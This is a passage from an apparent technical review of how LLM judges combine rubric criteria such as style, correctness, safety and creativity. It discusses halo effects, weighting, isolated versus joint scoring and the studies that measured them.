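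Other versions define failure and its consequences differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores an answer zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial advice, gives no overall score after a failed safety check and reports which checks failed.

Strict priority goes further than a floor by ranking models on the most important criterion and using the others only to break ties. Yorke's instruction to rate a more correct answer above a more helpful one works this way. Exact ties are rare with numerical scores, so a safety lead of 0.01 could decide the order even if it came from chance.

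Treating small gaps as ties can make the ranking inconsistent. Suppose the model with the higher safety score wins unless the gap is 2 points or less, in which case the model with the higher mean on the other criteria wins. A beats C and C beats B, because both pairs tie on safety and the winner has the higher mean. But B beats A because its safety score is 3.5 points higher, so no model beats both of the others.

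### When the order barely changes

In some benchmarks, the combination rule makes little difference to the ranking. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how models use financial tools, ranked 13 models by the average of nine measures. It then recomputed the ranking with the median, with equal weight for the automatic and LLM-judged measures, and with each measure left out in turn. In every version, the top three models stayed the same and at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed order.

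Pan and colleagues reanalysed 30,425 individual comparisons from the project by Petrova and colleagues, using people's verdicts on four criteria. In 78% of them, one model won at least one criterion and lost none, so no set of positive weights could reverse the result. When each weight had to be between 0.2 and 0.4, the winner was the same for all allowed weights in only another 2.5% of the comparisons.

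Stated weights also matter less when scores on different criteria rise and fall together. The United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index gave its four measures weights from 11% to 33%, but Paruolo and colleagues found that all four had roughly equal influence because they were strongly correlated.

A designer can test how much a ranking depends on its weights by recomputing it with many other sets of weights. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) did this with 2,000 random sets for a ranking of four judge models based on three measures. GPT-5.4-mini came first with essentially every set because it did best on all three. In the three-model example, the same test would produce different winners, since no model leads on every criterion.

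## Which criteria drive the overall verdict

When a program combines the criterion scores, the weights are visible in its formula. In Arena-Hard and similar benchmarks, the judge combines the criteria itself and returns only an overall verdict, so researchers have to infer the effective weights. They can compare a judge's criterion scores with its overall verdicts, or alter the answers in one respect and measure how far the score falls.

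### Style and the overall score

Feuer and colleagues tried both with their five-criterion template, which asks the judge for a verdict on each criterion and then an overall one. Most of their candidates were versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, that various groups had trained as chat assistants. The others were Llama-3-8B without that training, several GPT models and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. All the candidates answered the Arena-Hard questions, and GPT-4-0314 was the baseline.

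Each candidate had one score per criterion and one overall score. The researchers calculated the correlation between each criterion's scores and the overall scores across the candidates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table shows averages over four judges: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

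| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score | Standard deviation across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.04 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

With every judge, ranking the models by style alone gave the same order as ranking by overall score. The template states no weights, so the researchers had expected judges to weight the criteria about equally. They concluded that the judges instead favoured style and completeness and almost ignored some of the others. In their view, this explained why a version of Llama-3-8B that gave wordy, blandly polite answers could rank above a version of GPT-4.

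But a criterion can correlate strongly with the overall score across models even if the judge gives it no weight. Suppose a judge's overall score is just its correctness score. Four models score 2, 6, 7 and 8 for correctness and 1, 7, 7 and 9 for style. Style still correlates at 0.99 with the overall score, mainly because the weakest model is bad at both. OPT-125M and the untrained Llama-3-8B probably had the same effect in the experiment, since neither is much use as a chat assistant.

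A criterion can also influence the overall score without correlating with it. Suppose completeness makes up two thirds of the overall score and conciseness one third, and both vary equally across models. If the correlation between them is −0.5, because longer answers tend to be more complete, conciseness has zero correlation with the overall score. The 0.114 in the table therefore doesn't show that the judges ignored conciseness. The influence of safety is also hard to detect, because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores.

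It is also unclear whether the style score shapes the overall verdict or the judge's general impression of an answer shapes the style score, which psychologists call a halo effect. The template may strengthen the link between the two, because style is the last of the five criteria and the judge writes its style verdict immediately before the overall one.

Feuer and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on about 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, looking for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations among the criterion scores. Three factors accounted for 87% or more of the variance in the correctness, completeness and style scores, but for only 4% of the variance in safety. The judge's safety scores for individual answers were therefore almost unrelated to its scores on the other criteria, even though models' average safety scores had a correlation of 0.727 with their overall scores.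 The analysis left out the overall verdict, so it can't show whether safety influenced that verdict.

### Altering the answers

Altering an answer and judging it again gives more direct evidence, because the experimenter controls what changes. Feuer and colleagues made four altered sets of the answers from their highest-scoring candidate, one of the Llama-3-8B versions. GPT-4o-mini judged each set with the same template. The loss is a percentage of the original score, and the last column applies it to a starting score of 40.

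| Alteration | How the researchers made it | Loss | A score of 40 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answer with as few different words as possible | 8% | 36.8 |
| Wrong | The researchers changed one important fact | 13% | 34.8 |
| Concise | GPT-4o-mini made the answer as short as possible | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini made the tone as rude and jeering as possible | 96% | 1.6 |

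The researchers argued that the judge's weighting was wrong because a sarcastic tone is a minor fault and a false statement is a serious one. But the alterations differed in size. In one published example, a user asks about building a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. The wrong version changes one item in a long answer to recommend leaving the data in inconsistent formats. The sarcastic version mocks the user's idea from the first sentence almost to the end. The bland version reads much like the original.

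The template also asks for a conversational and friendly tone, so a judge that penalises sarcasm is following the rubric. The penalty may still be too large, but checking that would require human ratings of the same altered answers.

A small loss for a wrong fact could also mean that the judge missed the error. GPT-4 accepted most of the wrong mathematics answers it saw under the default MT-Bench prompt, and GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model. The correctness verdicts would fall sharply if the judge detected the errors but gave them little weight, and would hardly change if it missed them. The published results give only the overall loss, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

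The loss for concise answers is harder to explain. The template's instructions favour short answers, yet shortening the answers cut their score by nearly two thirds. This may be partly because the rewriting instructions also called for removing "helpful tips and commentary", which could make an answer less complete. But GPT-4o-mini didn't reward all extra material. Adding references to another model's answers lowered that model's score by 48% or 49%, depending on the method, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

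*Judging the Judges* (2026) isolated the effect of presentation by comparing plain prose with the same content formatted in markdown, with headings, bold text and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five LLM judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample is small, but the gap supports the claim that many judges overvalue presentation. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports a similar problem when judges assess scientific ideas.

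### Predicting single verdicts

A year after the template experiments, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked at individual verdicts instead of model averages. They converted every verdict to a number from 1 to 5 and fitted a regression that predicts the overall verdict from the criterion verdicts in the same reply:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

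Here *oᵢ* is the overall verdict in comparison *i*, *f<sub>ij</sub>* is the verdict on criterion *j*, and *k* is the number of criteria, in this case five. The coefficient *β<sub>j</sub>* estimates the criterion's effective weight, and *εᵢ* is the part of the verdict that the formula fails to predict. The quality of the fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

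where *ôᵢ* is the predicted verdict and *ō* is the average verdict. An *R*² of 1 means that the criterion verdicts predict every overall verdict exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing the average each time. The researchers also fitted a polynomial version, which adds the square of each criterion verdict and the product of each pair, so that one criterion's influence can depend on another. They called the larger of the two *R*² values schematic adherence.

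| Judge | *R*², linear | *R*², polynomial | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

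The researchers concluded that many popular judges don't apply the rubric they receive. Others built on that interpretation in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), which uses the square root of 1 − *R*² to measure a judge's implicit bias. For GPT-4o-mini, this value is about 0.51.

The prompt may also cause some of the unexplained variance. The 2025 template keeps the five criteria but adds an instruction to consider how much each should count for the particular task and subject. A judge that follows this instruction will weight the criteria differently on different questions, but the regression fits one set of weights to all of them.

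Suppose a judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for half the questions and entirely on style for the rest, and the two criteria vary equally and independently. Its overall verdict always follows from its criterion verdicts, but the best single formula gives each criterion a weight of 0.5 and reaches an *R*² of only 0.5. Criteria are often correlated, which raises this figure. With a correlation of 0.8, *R*² would be 0.9. Feuer and colleagues defined a version with separate weights for each cluster of questions, which would help show whether a judge's weights vary in this way, but their table gives only the pooled fits.

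The scoring program also could not read some replies and recorded them as "no preference". This affected 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's criterion verdicts. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the rate was 13% to 21% without reasoning and 8% or 40% with reasoning, depending on the set of models and the baseline. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to give a readable safety verdict a third of the time.

These failures probably account for only part of the poor fit. Suppose a judge's overall verdicts follow its criterion verdicts perfectly, but the program replaces all the criterion verdicts with ties in 21% of comparisons. If the verdicts average out to a tie, *R*² falls from 1 to 0.79. More lopsided verdicts would lower it further, but are unlikely to bring it down to 0.1. Random variation between runs can also lower the fit, because no formula can predict it.

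*R*² measures whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other, not whether they are right, so a high *R*² doesn't prove that the judge follows the rubric, either. A judge that formed one general impression of an answer and copied it into all six verdicts would have an *R*² of 1, even if it had never considered the criteria separately.

### The near-perfect fit after conversion

When Feuer and colleagues repeated the regression on Arena-Hard's final model scores instead of single verdicts, the linear *R*² rose to 0.998 and the polynomial *R*² to 1.000. They argued that converting the verdicts to ratings hides their disorder.

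Their three sets contain 12, 10 and 12 models, and they don't state how many data points they used for this fit. The polynomial has 21 coefficients: one constant, five for the criteria, five for their squares and ten for the products of pairs. With 12 models, it could fit any scores perfectly, including random ones. The linear formula has six coefficients, and fitting it to random scores for 12 models would give an average *R*² of 5/11, or about 0.45.

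The linear fit of 0.998 is well above that, but it isn't surprising, because style alone had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score in the 2024 experiment, and 0.999 squared is also 0.998. Averaging hundreds of verdicts per model removes most of the variation between questions, with or without a Bradley–Terry fit. A judge's individual verdicts can therefore be hard to predict from its criterion scores even when its final ranking follows them closely.

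### What newer judges give weight to

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study with recent judges, reports different results. The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges pick the better answer in each pair. The judges ranged in size from a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters to Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. In separate calls, each judge also decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and harmfulness. The researchers asked every attribute question with the answers in both orders and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same.

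They then estimated each judge's weights with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the judge prefers answer A:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k w_k d_k)}}$$

The value *d<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the judge found more of attribute *k* in answer A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent verdict. The weight *w<sub>k</sub>* measures how strongly that attribute affects the overall choice, and *b* is a constant. The researchers excluded two small judges from this analysis because those judges picked the second answer about 80% of the time regardless of content.

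For the other 19 judges, the formula predicted about 82% of overall verdicts. It did just as well for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 model, the judge with the worst fit in 2025. By rough comparison, a formula with an *R*² of 0.1 would predict the right winner only about 60% of the time if the scores were normally distributed. The two studies used different answers, and Cao and colleagues used 87 attributes instead of five. They also collected the attribute verdicts separately and didn't ask the judge to choose weights for each subject. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the unexplained variance in 2025 came from the setup rather than arbitrary judging.

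The weights differed between judges. Each judge's weights were consistent across two halves of the data, with a reliability of at least 0.91 (where 1 is perfect), but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61. All 19 judges gave positive weight to correctness and to the quality of an answer's strategy. But Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Among the 15 attributes with published detailed figures, the weight given to harmfulness varied the most between judges. So the 2024 finding that one criterion dominates with every judge doesn't hold for this larger group.

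Judges can agree on each answer's strengths and still disagree on which answer is better overall. For one pair of answers about home workouts, all 19 judges found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found answer A more insightful. Yet eight preferred A overall and 11 preferred B.

Judges can choose different winners because they weigh the criteria differently or because they disagree about which answer does better on a criterion. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. So judges differ over harmfulness mostly in how much weight they give it, but they often disagree about which answer has its facts right.

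The differences in weights also have a limited effect on most verdicts. When Cao and colleagues replaced every judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the share of verdicts that the formula predicted fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. When they replaced the attribute verdicts instead, it fell to 73.9%, though the two substitutions aren't changes of equal size. Judges evidently share enough priorities that one model's weights predict most of another's choices. Different weights are more likely to change the verdict in close contests, such as those between neighbours on a leaderboard.

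### Whether instructions change the result

If LLM judges bring their own priorities, a more detailed rubric might make little difference. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested this on eight datasets in which people had scored texts on 34 criteria in total. The LLM judges scored the same texts with three prompts. One asked only for the quality of the response, another named a criterion, and the most detailed also defined the criterion and described what each score meant. The researchers averaged 20 scores per text to reduce random variation, then correlated the averages with the human scores.

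| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4-Turbo, but defining it added almost nothing. Llama 3 8B gained more from the definition, while Phi-3 did worse with it. Murugadoss and colleagues report an overall gain of at most about 4% from detailed rubrics.

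Some criteria were exceptions. Definitions helped most with unusual qualities, such as whether a story contains a surprise. For harmlessness, the correlation rose from 0.486 with the general prompt to 0.749 with the criterion's name and 0.928 with the full rubric. But those figures may rest on very few examples. The researchers also measured how predictable each text was to the judge model without any prompt. For harmlessness, this measure had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with the human scores, which would be remarkable in a large sample.

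The experiment measured how closely the judges' scores agreed with human scores, not how far the scores moved. A rubric could change many scores without bringing them closer to the human ones. And if a judge's default interpretation of "fluency" already matches the human raters', defining the term changes nothing, even if the judge follows the definition exactly.

A rubric that conflicts with the judge's habits is a harder test. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rubric scales but kept the description of each level, so a low number could now stand for the best answer. After converting the scores back, the researchers found that they differed from the original scores more than two identical runs differed from each other, so the judges were partly responding to the numbers themselves. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop in agreement of any judge on three benchmarks.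 It also had the highest schematic adherence in 2025, so the two measures don't capture the same thing.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a classifier could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. This is weaker evidence of a fault, since some criteria are easier to meet than others.

Cao and colleagues tested whether a rubric moves the weights a judge gives to different attributes in the intended direction. For each dataset, their target was the set of weights that best predicted the reference labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmark designers. They then gave four judges a rubric naming the six most important attributes. Agreement with the labels rose for all four, by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points. Three judges' weights moved closer to the target, one of them only barely, while Qwen3.5-4B's moved further away. Naming a criterion in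 a rubric can therefore improve a judge's verdicts without giving the rubric's writer control over that criterion's weight.

None of these rubrics includes a rule for resolving conflicts between criteria. Pan and colleagues tested one that does. Under their rule, a judge may name a winner only if that answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise, the judge must call the result undetermined. The rule expressly forbids weights and majority voting.

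Six open models with reasoning switched off received only a list showing which answer had won each criterion. They broke the rule in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted. Some of these choices depended on the order of the answers. In the 577 cases where a judge chose the same answer in both orders, it always picked the one that had won more criteria. The judges were therefore weighting the criteria equally in those cases rather than favoring style, but they had no text whose style could influence them. With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments.

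GPT-6.1-sol followed the rule even when it had to assess the criteria itself. It named no winner in any of 400 presentations of conflicting answers to short, checkable tasks. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it had named a winner in 176 presentations. The two prompts also used different output formats, so the rule may not explain the whole change.

Open-ended answers were harder to judge. Pan and colleagues selected pairs for which four human raters agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness pointed to different winners. GPT-6.1-sol, using the same strict rule, still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each of those verdicts was consistent with its own assessment of the criteria, so it had applied the rule correctly but hadn't found the conflict that the human raters saw.

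## Whether scoring helpfulness, relevance and creativity separately changes the order

A judge that returns only an overall verdict determines how much each criterion counts. A designer can set those weights instead by having the judge score helpfulness, relevance and creativity separately and combining the scores with a program. This only helps if the judge can tell the criteria apart. If it gives the answers it prefers high scores on every criterion, the separate scores carry the same information and the order of the models hardly changes.

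### Three ways to score the same answers

- **One overall verdict:** the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single score or preference, as in Arena-Hard.
- **Joint scoring:** the judge scores every criterion in one reply, as under the five-criterion template of Feuer and colleagues. It may add an overall verdict at the end.
- **Isolated scoring:** the judge receives one criterion per call and never sees the other criteria or its own scores for them.

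In the rice example, an overall preference for answer B doesn't show what B did better. If the judge scored each quality separately, B might score higher on helpfulness and A on conciseness. Readers who want short answers could then give conciseness more weight without collecting new verdicts. The leaderboard could also publish a ranking for each quality, and a different model might come first in each.

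### Early proposals for separate scores

Wu and Aji (2023) made one of the first proposals to score criteria separately, in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write 12 types of answer to 40 general questions. Some types were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Half the types were about 100 words long, and the other half were shorter versions of about 50 words. Wu and Aji treated each type as a separate model, and the judge compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons.

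They turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess that serves the same purpose as Bradley–Terry strengths. Every model starts at 1,000. Before each comparison, the ratings *R* give model A an expected score *E*, and the result *S* (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) then moves its rating:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A' = R_A + 32\,(S_A - E_A)$$

If two models are both rated 1,000, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The order of comparisons affects the ratings, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders.

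GPT-4 first gave overall preferences. It then judged accuracy, helpfulness and language in three independent queries, which produced a separate rating for each. These are some of the results:

| Answer type | Overall | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1482 | 1200 | 1384 | 1415 |
| Correct, short | 1096 | 1158 | 1009 | 1199 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1206 | 993 | 1248 | 1200 |
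| Several major factual errors, long | 861 | 794 | 926 | 995 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, long | 771 | 1018 | 908 | 560 |

Overall, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, equivalent to winning about 65% of comparisons. On accuracy, the short correct answers led by 165 points, equivalent to winning about 72%. Long answers with major errors also beat ungrammatical correct ones overall but lost to them on accuracy.

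The 12 answer types form 66 pairs. The helpfulness ranking orders only 3 of these pairs differently from the overall ranking, while the accuracy ranking orders 17 differently. GPT-4's overall judgments therefore closely matched its judgments of helpfulness, and it generally judged longer answers to be more helpful.

This experiment made it more likely that separate scoring would change the order, because Wu and Aji built in trade-offs that real chat models seldom show, such as perfect facts with broken grammar. Even so, the long correct answers came first on every criterion. The definition of helpfulness included relevance and depth, so the helpfulness scores don't isolate relevance. The researchers left out writing and role-play questions, so the results don't cover creativity.

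Scoring each criterion separately didn't help every kind of judge. When paid online workers rated accuracy alone, they gave 955 points to short answers with major errors and 963 to short correct ones. A judge who doesn't check the facts can't produce a useful accuracy score, even when accuracy is scored separately.

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim et al., 2023) divided quality into 12 skills, including comprehension, conciseness, harmlessness and insightfulness, which covers creative perspectives. For each of 1,740 requests, GPT-4 picked the three skills that mattered most. It then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on those skills, using a reference answer and a description of what each score meant. Among four commercial models, Claude led on comprehension, insightfulness, completeness and awareness of its own limits, while GPT-3.5 led on logic and background knowledge.

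A single score would not have shown that split. But GPT-4 scored each request on only three skills, so the scores for logic and insightfulness come largely from different requests. The change of leader may therefore be due to the different requests as well as the different criteria.

Ye and colleagues also compared GPT-4's scores with human scores on 200 requests. The skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.680 with the human scores, against 0.641 for a single overall score. This comparison favours separate scoring because the researchers copied the overall score to every skill before calculating the correlation, so the copied scores could not reflect differences between skills. Removing the reference answer lowered the correlation to 0.516, a much larger change than separating the skills made.

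### How the halo effect works against separation

Thorndike described the halo effect in human ratings in 1920. A rater's general impression can raise or lower the scores for separate qualities. For example, a dull opening can lower an answer's score for factual accuracy.

Suppose model A deserves 8 for relevance and 5 for creativity, while model B deserves 7 and 8. The judge's general impression of each model is the average of the two, so 6.5 for A and 7.5 for B. If every score it gives is half the deserved score and half the general impression, the table changes as follows:

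| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, deserved | 8 | 7 |
| Relevance, with halo | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Creativity, deserved | 5 | 8 |
| Creativity, with halo | 5.75 | 7.75 |
| Equal weights, with or without halo | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Relevance weighted 0.8, without halo | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Relevance weighted 0.8, with halo | 6.95 | 7.35 |

The halo effect erases A's lead on relevance. With equal weights, the totals are the same as before, so the final ranking doesn't show the change. But if a designer weights relevance four times as heavily as creativity, B wins when A should. Designers therefore lose much of the control over the ranking that weighting separate scores is supposed to give them.

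The halo effect is hard to measure because good answers often do have several good qualities. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate the halo effect from real quality using 12 LLM judges, which scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. Sunkavalli then calculated how strongly the differences between a judge's actual and predicted scores correlated across competencies. If a judge scores the same essay higher than predicted on grammar, argument and structure, that suggests a halo effect.

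The average correlation between the unpredicted parts was 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The ordinary correlations between the judges' scores were much higher (0.48 to 0.79), mostly because people who write well tend to do well on all five competencies. A high correlation between two criteria is therefore weak evidence of a halo effect.

Human raters show halo too. On two sets of English essays, no LLM judge showed more halo than the more susceptible of two trained human raters. Sunkavalli still treats the comparison as unresolved because an earlier version, which used different essays for people and LLM judges, had suggested the opposite. Grading essays is also a different task from judging chat answers.

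### Why correlated criteria are hard to interpret

The best-known result on chat answers has the same problem. When Feuer and colleagues applied their five-criterion template to Arena-Hard in 2025, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93 when averaged over four judges. They called this factor collapse, because the five criteria behave almost like one, and concluded that the benchmark lacks discriminant validity.

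A set of measurements has discriminant validity if measures of different things give different results. Adults are heavier and taller than children, but the heavier of two adults is often the shorter one. If weight and height always ranked people in the same order, one of the measurements would be redundant. Likewise, relevance and creativity scores should sometimes rank models differently.

One measure Feuer and colleagues use, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, compares correlations across questions:

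$$\text{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{\bar r_{ij}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{ii}\,\bar r_{jj}}}$$

Here *r̄<sub>ij</sub>* is the average correlation between scores on criterion *i* and scores on criterion *j*, while *r̄<sub>ii</sub>* and *r̄<sub>jj</sub>* are the average correlations between scores on the same criterion for different questions. If relevance scores on different questions correlate at 0.40, creativity scores also correlate at 0.40, and relevance correlates with creativity at 0.38, the ratio is 0.95. A model's relevance score on one question then predicts its creativity score on another almost as well as it predicts its relevance score there, so scoring the two criteria separately adds little information.

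Correlations above 0.93 could have several causes. The judges may have a strong halo effect. The template's definitions of correctness and conciseness also overlap, because both favour short answers. The 12 models in this set again include two very weak ones, OPT-125M and the untrained Llama-3-8B, which can inflate the correlations.

A correlation of 0.93 also leaves room for many models to change places. With 12 models, swapping every neighbouring pair (first with second, third with fourth, and so on) gives a rank correlation of 0.96. Every criterion could therefore have a different top model even when the rankings are this strongly correlated.

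Altering the answers is a better test of whether a judge confuses criteria. A text altered to be less fluent should lose points for fluency but not for relevance. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 such alterations covering 11 qualities for *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* and had people check their effects. They concluded that LLM judges confuse criteria. They had first written consistent definitions, so vague wording in older rubrics is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on LLM judges, treats confusing fluency with relevance as a failure of discriminant validity.

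### One call or several

If the halo effect arises because the judge writes all its scores in one reply, scoring each competency in a separate call should reduce it. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper judges. The median correlation between the unpredicted parts of the scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. About half the halo remained, which makes sense because a judge still reads the whole essay in every call and can form the same general impression.

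Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily change the ranking. Feuer and colleagues had judges score Arena-Hard answers on correctness, conciseness and style one at a time, using two baseline models. The scores changed dramatically compared with joint scoring, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. This suggests that writing all the scores in one reply wasn't the main reason the criteria produced such similar rankings.

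However, the test left out safety and completeness, which is the template's closest equivalent to helpfulness. The template has no relevance criterion and includes creativity only as part of style. The test also used the set with the two very weak models, which are likely to rank last whichever criteria are used. A "largely stable" ranking could still include adjacent models swapping places.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used more recent judges to compare joint and isolated scoring. They used nine sets of human-rated texts, including essays by English learners, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Three inexpensive judges scored 5,003 text-criterion pairs, once with the whole rubric and once with a single criterion per call.

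| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain from seeing the whole rubric | +1.5 points | +1.4 points | +0.3 points |
| The same, without the learner essays | −0.5 points | −0.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Verdicts that differ between the two modes | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differ when a sample runs again unchanged | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

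Showing judges the whole rubric instead of one criterion at a time made a statistically clear difference to their accuracy, measured as agreement with human ratings, in only 4 of the 27 combinations of judge and text set. On the learner essays, seeing the whole rubric raised accuracy by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on answers to questions from an online forum and Gemini's by 4.5 on chat assistants' replies. In 16 other combinations, the two methods were within 5 points of each other. Without the learner essays, none of the three judges showed a clear overall difference.

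The modes still disagreed on more verdicts than random variation would explain. On the sample that the researchers reran, switching modes changed 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points more verdicts than an identical rerun did. The effect also varied by criterion. On the learner essays, Luna's accuracy on syntax rose from 13.2% to 30.6% when it saw the whole rubric, while its accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6%. A ranking based on one criterion could therefore change even when average accuracy doesn't. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't rank models, so their results can't show how often that happens.

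These results give little reason to expect isolated scoring to be more accurate. The same researchers had made it the default in *Autorubric* (2026), their open-source framework for rubric-based judging, to reduce halo effects. In the comparison, isolated scoring took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because the judge has to reason about each criterion in either mode.

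Both modes also produced many wrong scores. On HelpSteer2, the set of chat assistants' replies, a fixed guess matched the human rating 60% of the time, more often than any of the three judges did in either mode. Accuracy can also vary between criteria. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found that LLM judges agreed with dietitians on 68% of overall preferences and with clinical psychologists on 64%, and that agreement varied on questions about specific qualities. A separate column for each criterion can make a leaderboard look more precise than it is.

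### Creativity as the hard case

Creativity has a clearer meaning in research than in most judge prompts. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) uses a common research definition, that a creative answer is both novel and appropriate to the request, so a novel advertising slogan isn't creative if it has nothing to do with the product.

Under this definition, creativity includes much of what rubrics call relevance, so the two scores should correlate even if the judge has no halo effect, and an irrelevant answer would lose points on both. A designer who wants independent criteria could define creativity as originality alone, but then a bizarre answer could get the highest creativity score.

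Bhat and colleagues, who work at the advertising technology company Springboards.ai, tested how well LLM judges agree with people about creative work. Sixteen models wrote consumer insights, campaign ideas and "wild ideas" for 100 brands. In 11,012 comparisons, 678 advertising and marketing professionals picked the response they preferred without using a rubric. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs, with the responses shown in both orders.

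Each judge used three different rubrics. One rewarded a single clear idea in a confident tone, one rewarded surprising ideas that still fitted the brief, and one balanced originality with writing quality. The researchers compared each resulting ranking with the human one, separately for the three types of request. These are the average rank correlations across the three types:

| Judge | Clear idea | Surprise | Originality and craft |
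|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Bhat and colleagues describe the correlations as typically 0.35 or lower, although 11 of the 27 are higher. They range from 0.04, for Gemini judging insights under the surprise rubric, to 0.63, for Claude judging wild ideas under the balanced rubric.

The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of rubric. Averaged over the other factors, the correlation ranged from 0.23 with Gemini to 0.43 with Claude, but only from 0.31 to 0.37 across the three rubrics. The researchers report that changing the judge often reordered the models. For example, Gemini ranked Llama 3.1 405B comparatively high on campaign ideas. Switching from the clear-idea rubric to the surprise rubric left the orderings broadly similar, although Llama 3.1 405B rose on insights.

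The correlations are low partly because the professionals saw little difference between the models. The model they ranked highest would beat the one they ranked lowest only about 61% of the time. If the votes were divided evenly, each model took part in about 460 comparisons per type of request, which gives its win rate a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Within a single type of request, the best and worst models' win rates usually differed by only about 7 points. This makes many positions in the human ranking uncertain, so even a judge with the same preferences as the professionals would have fallen well short of a correlation of 1.

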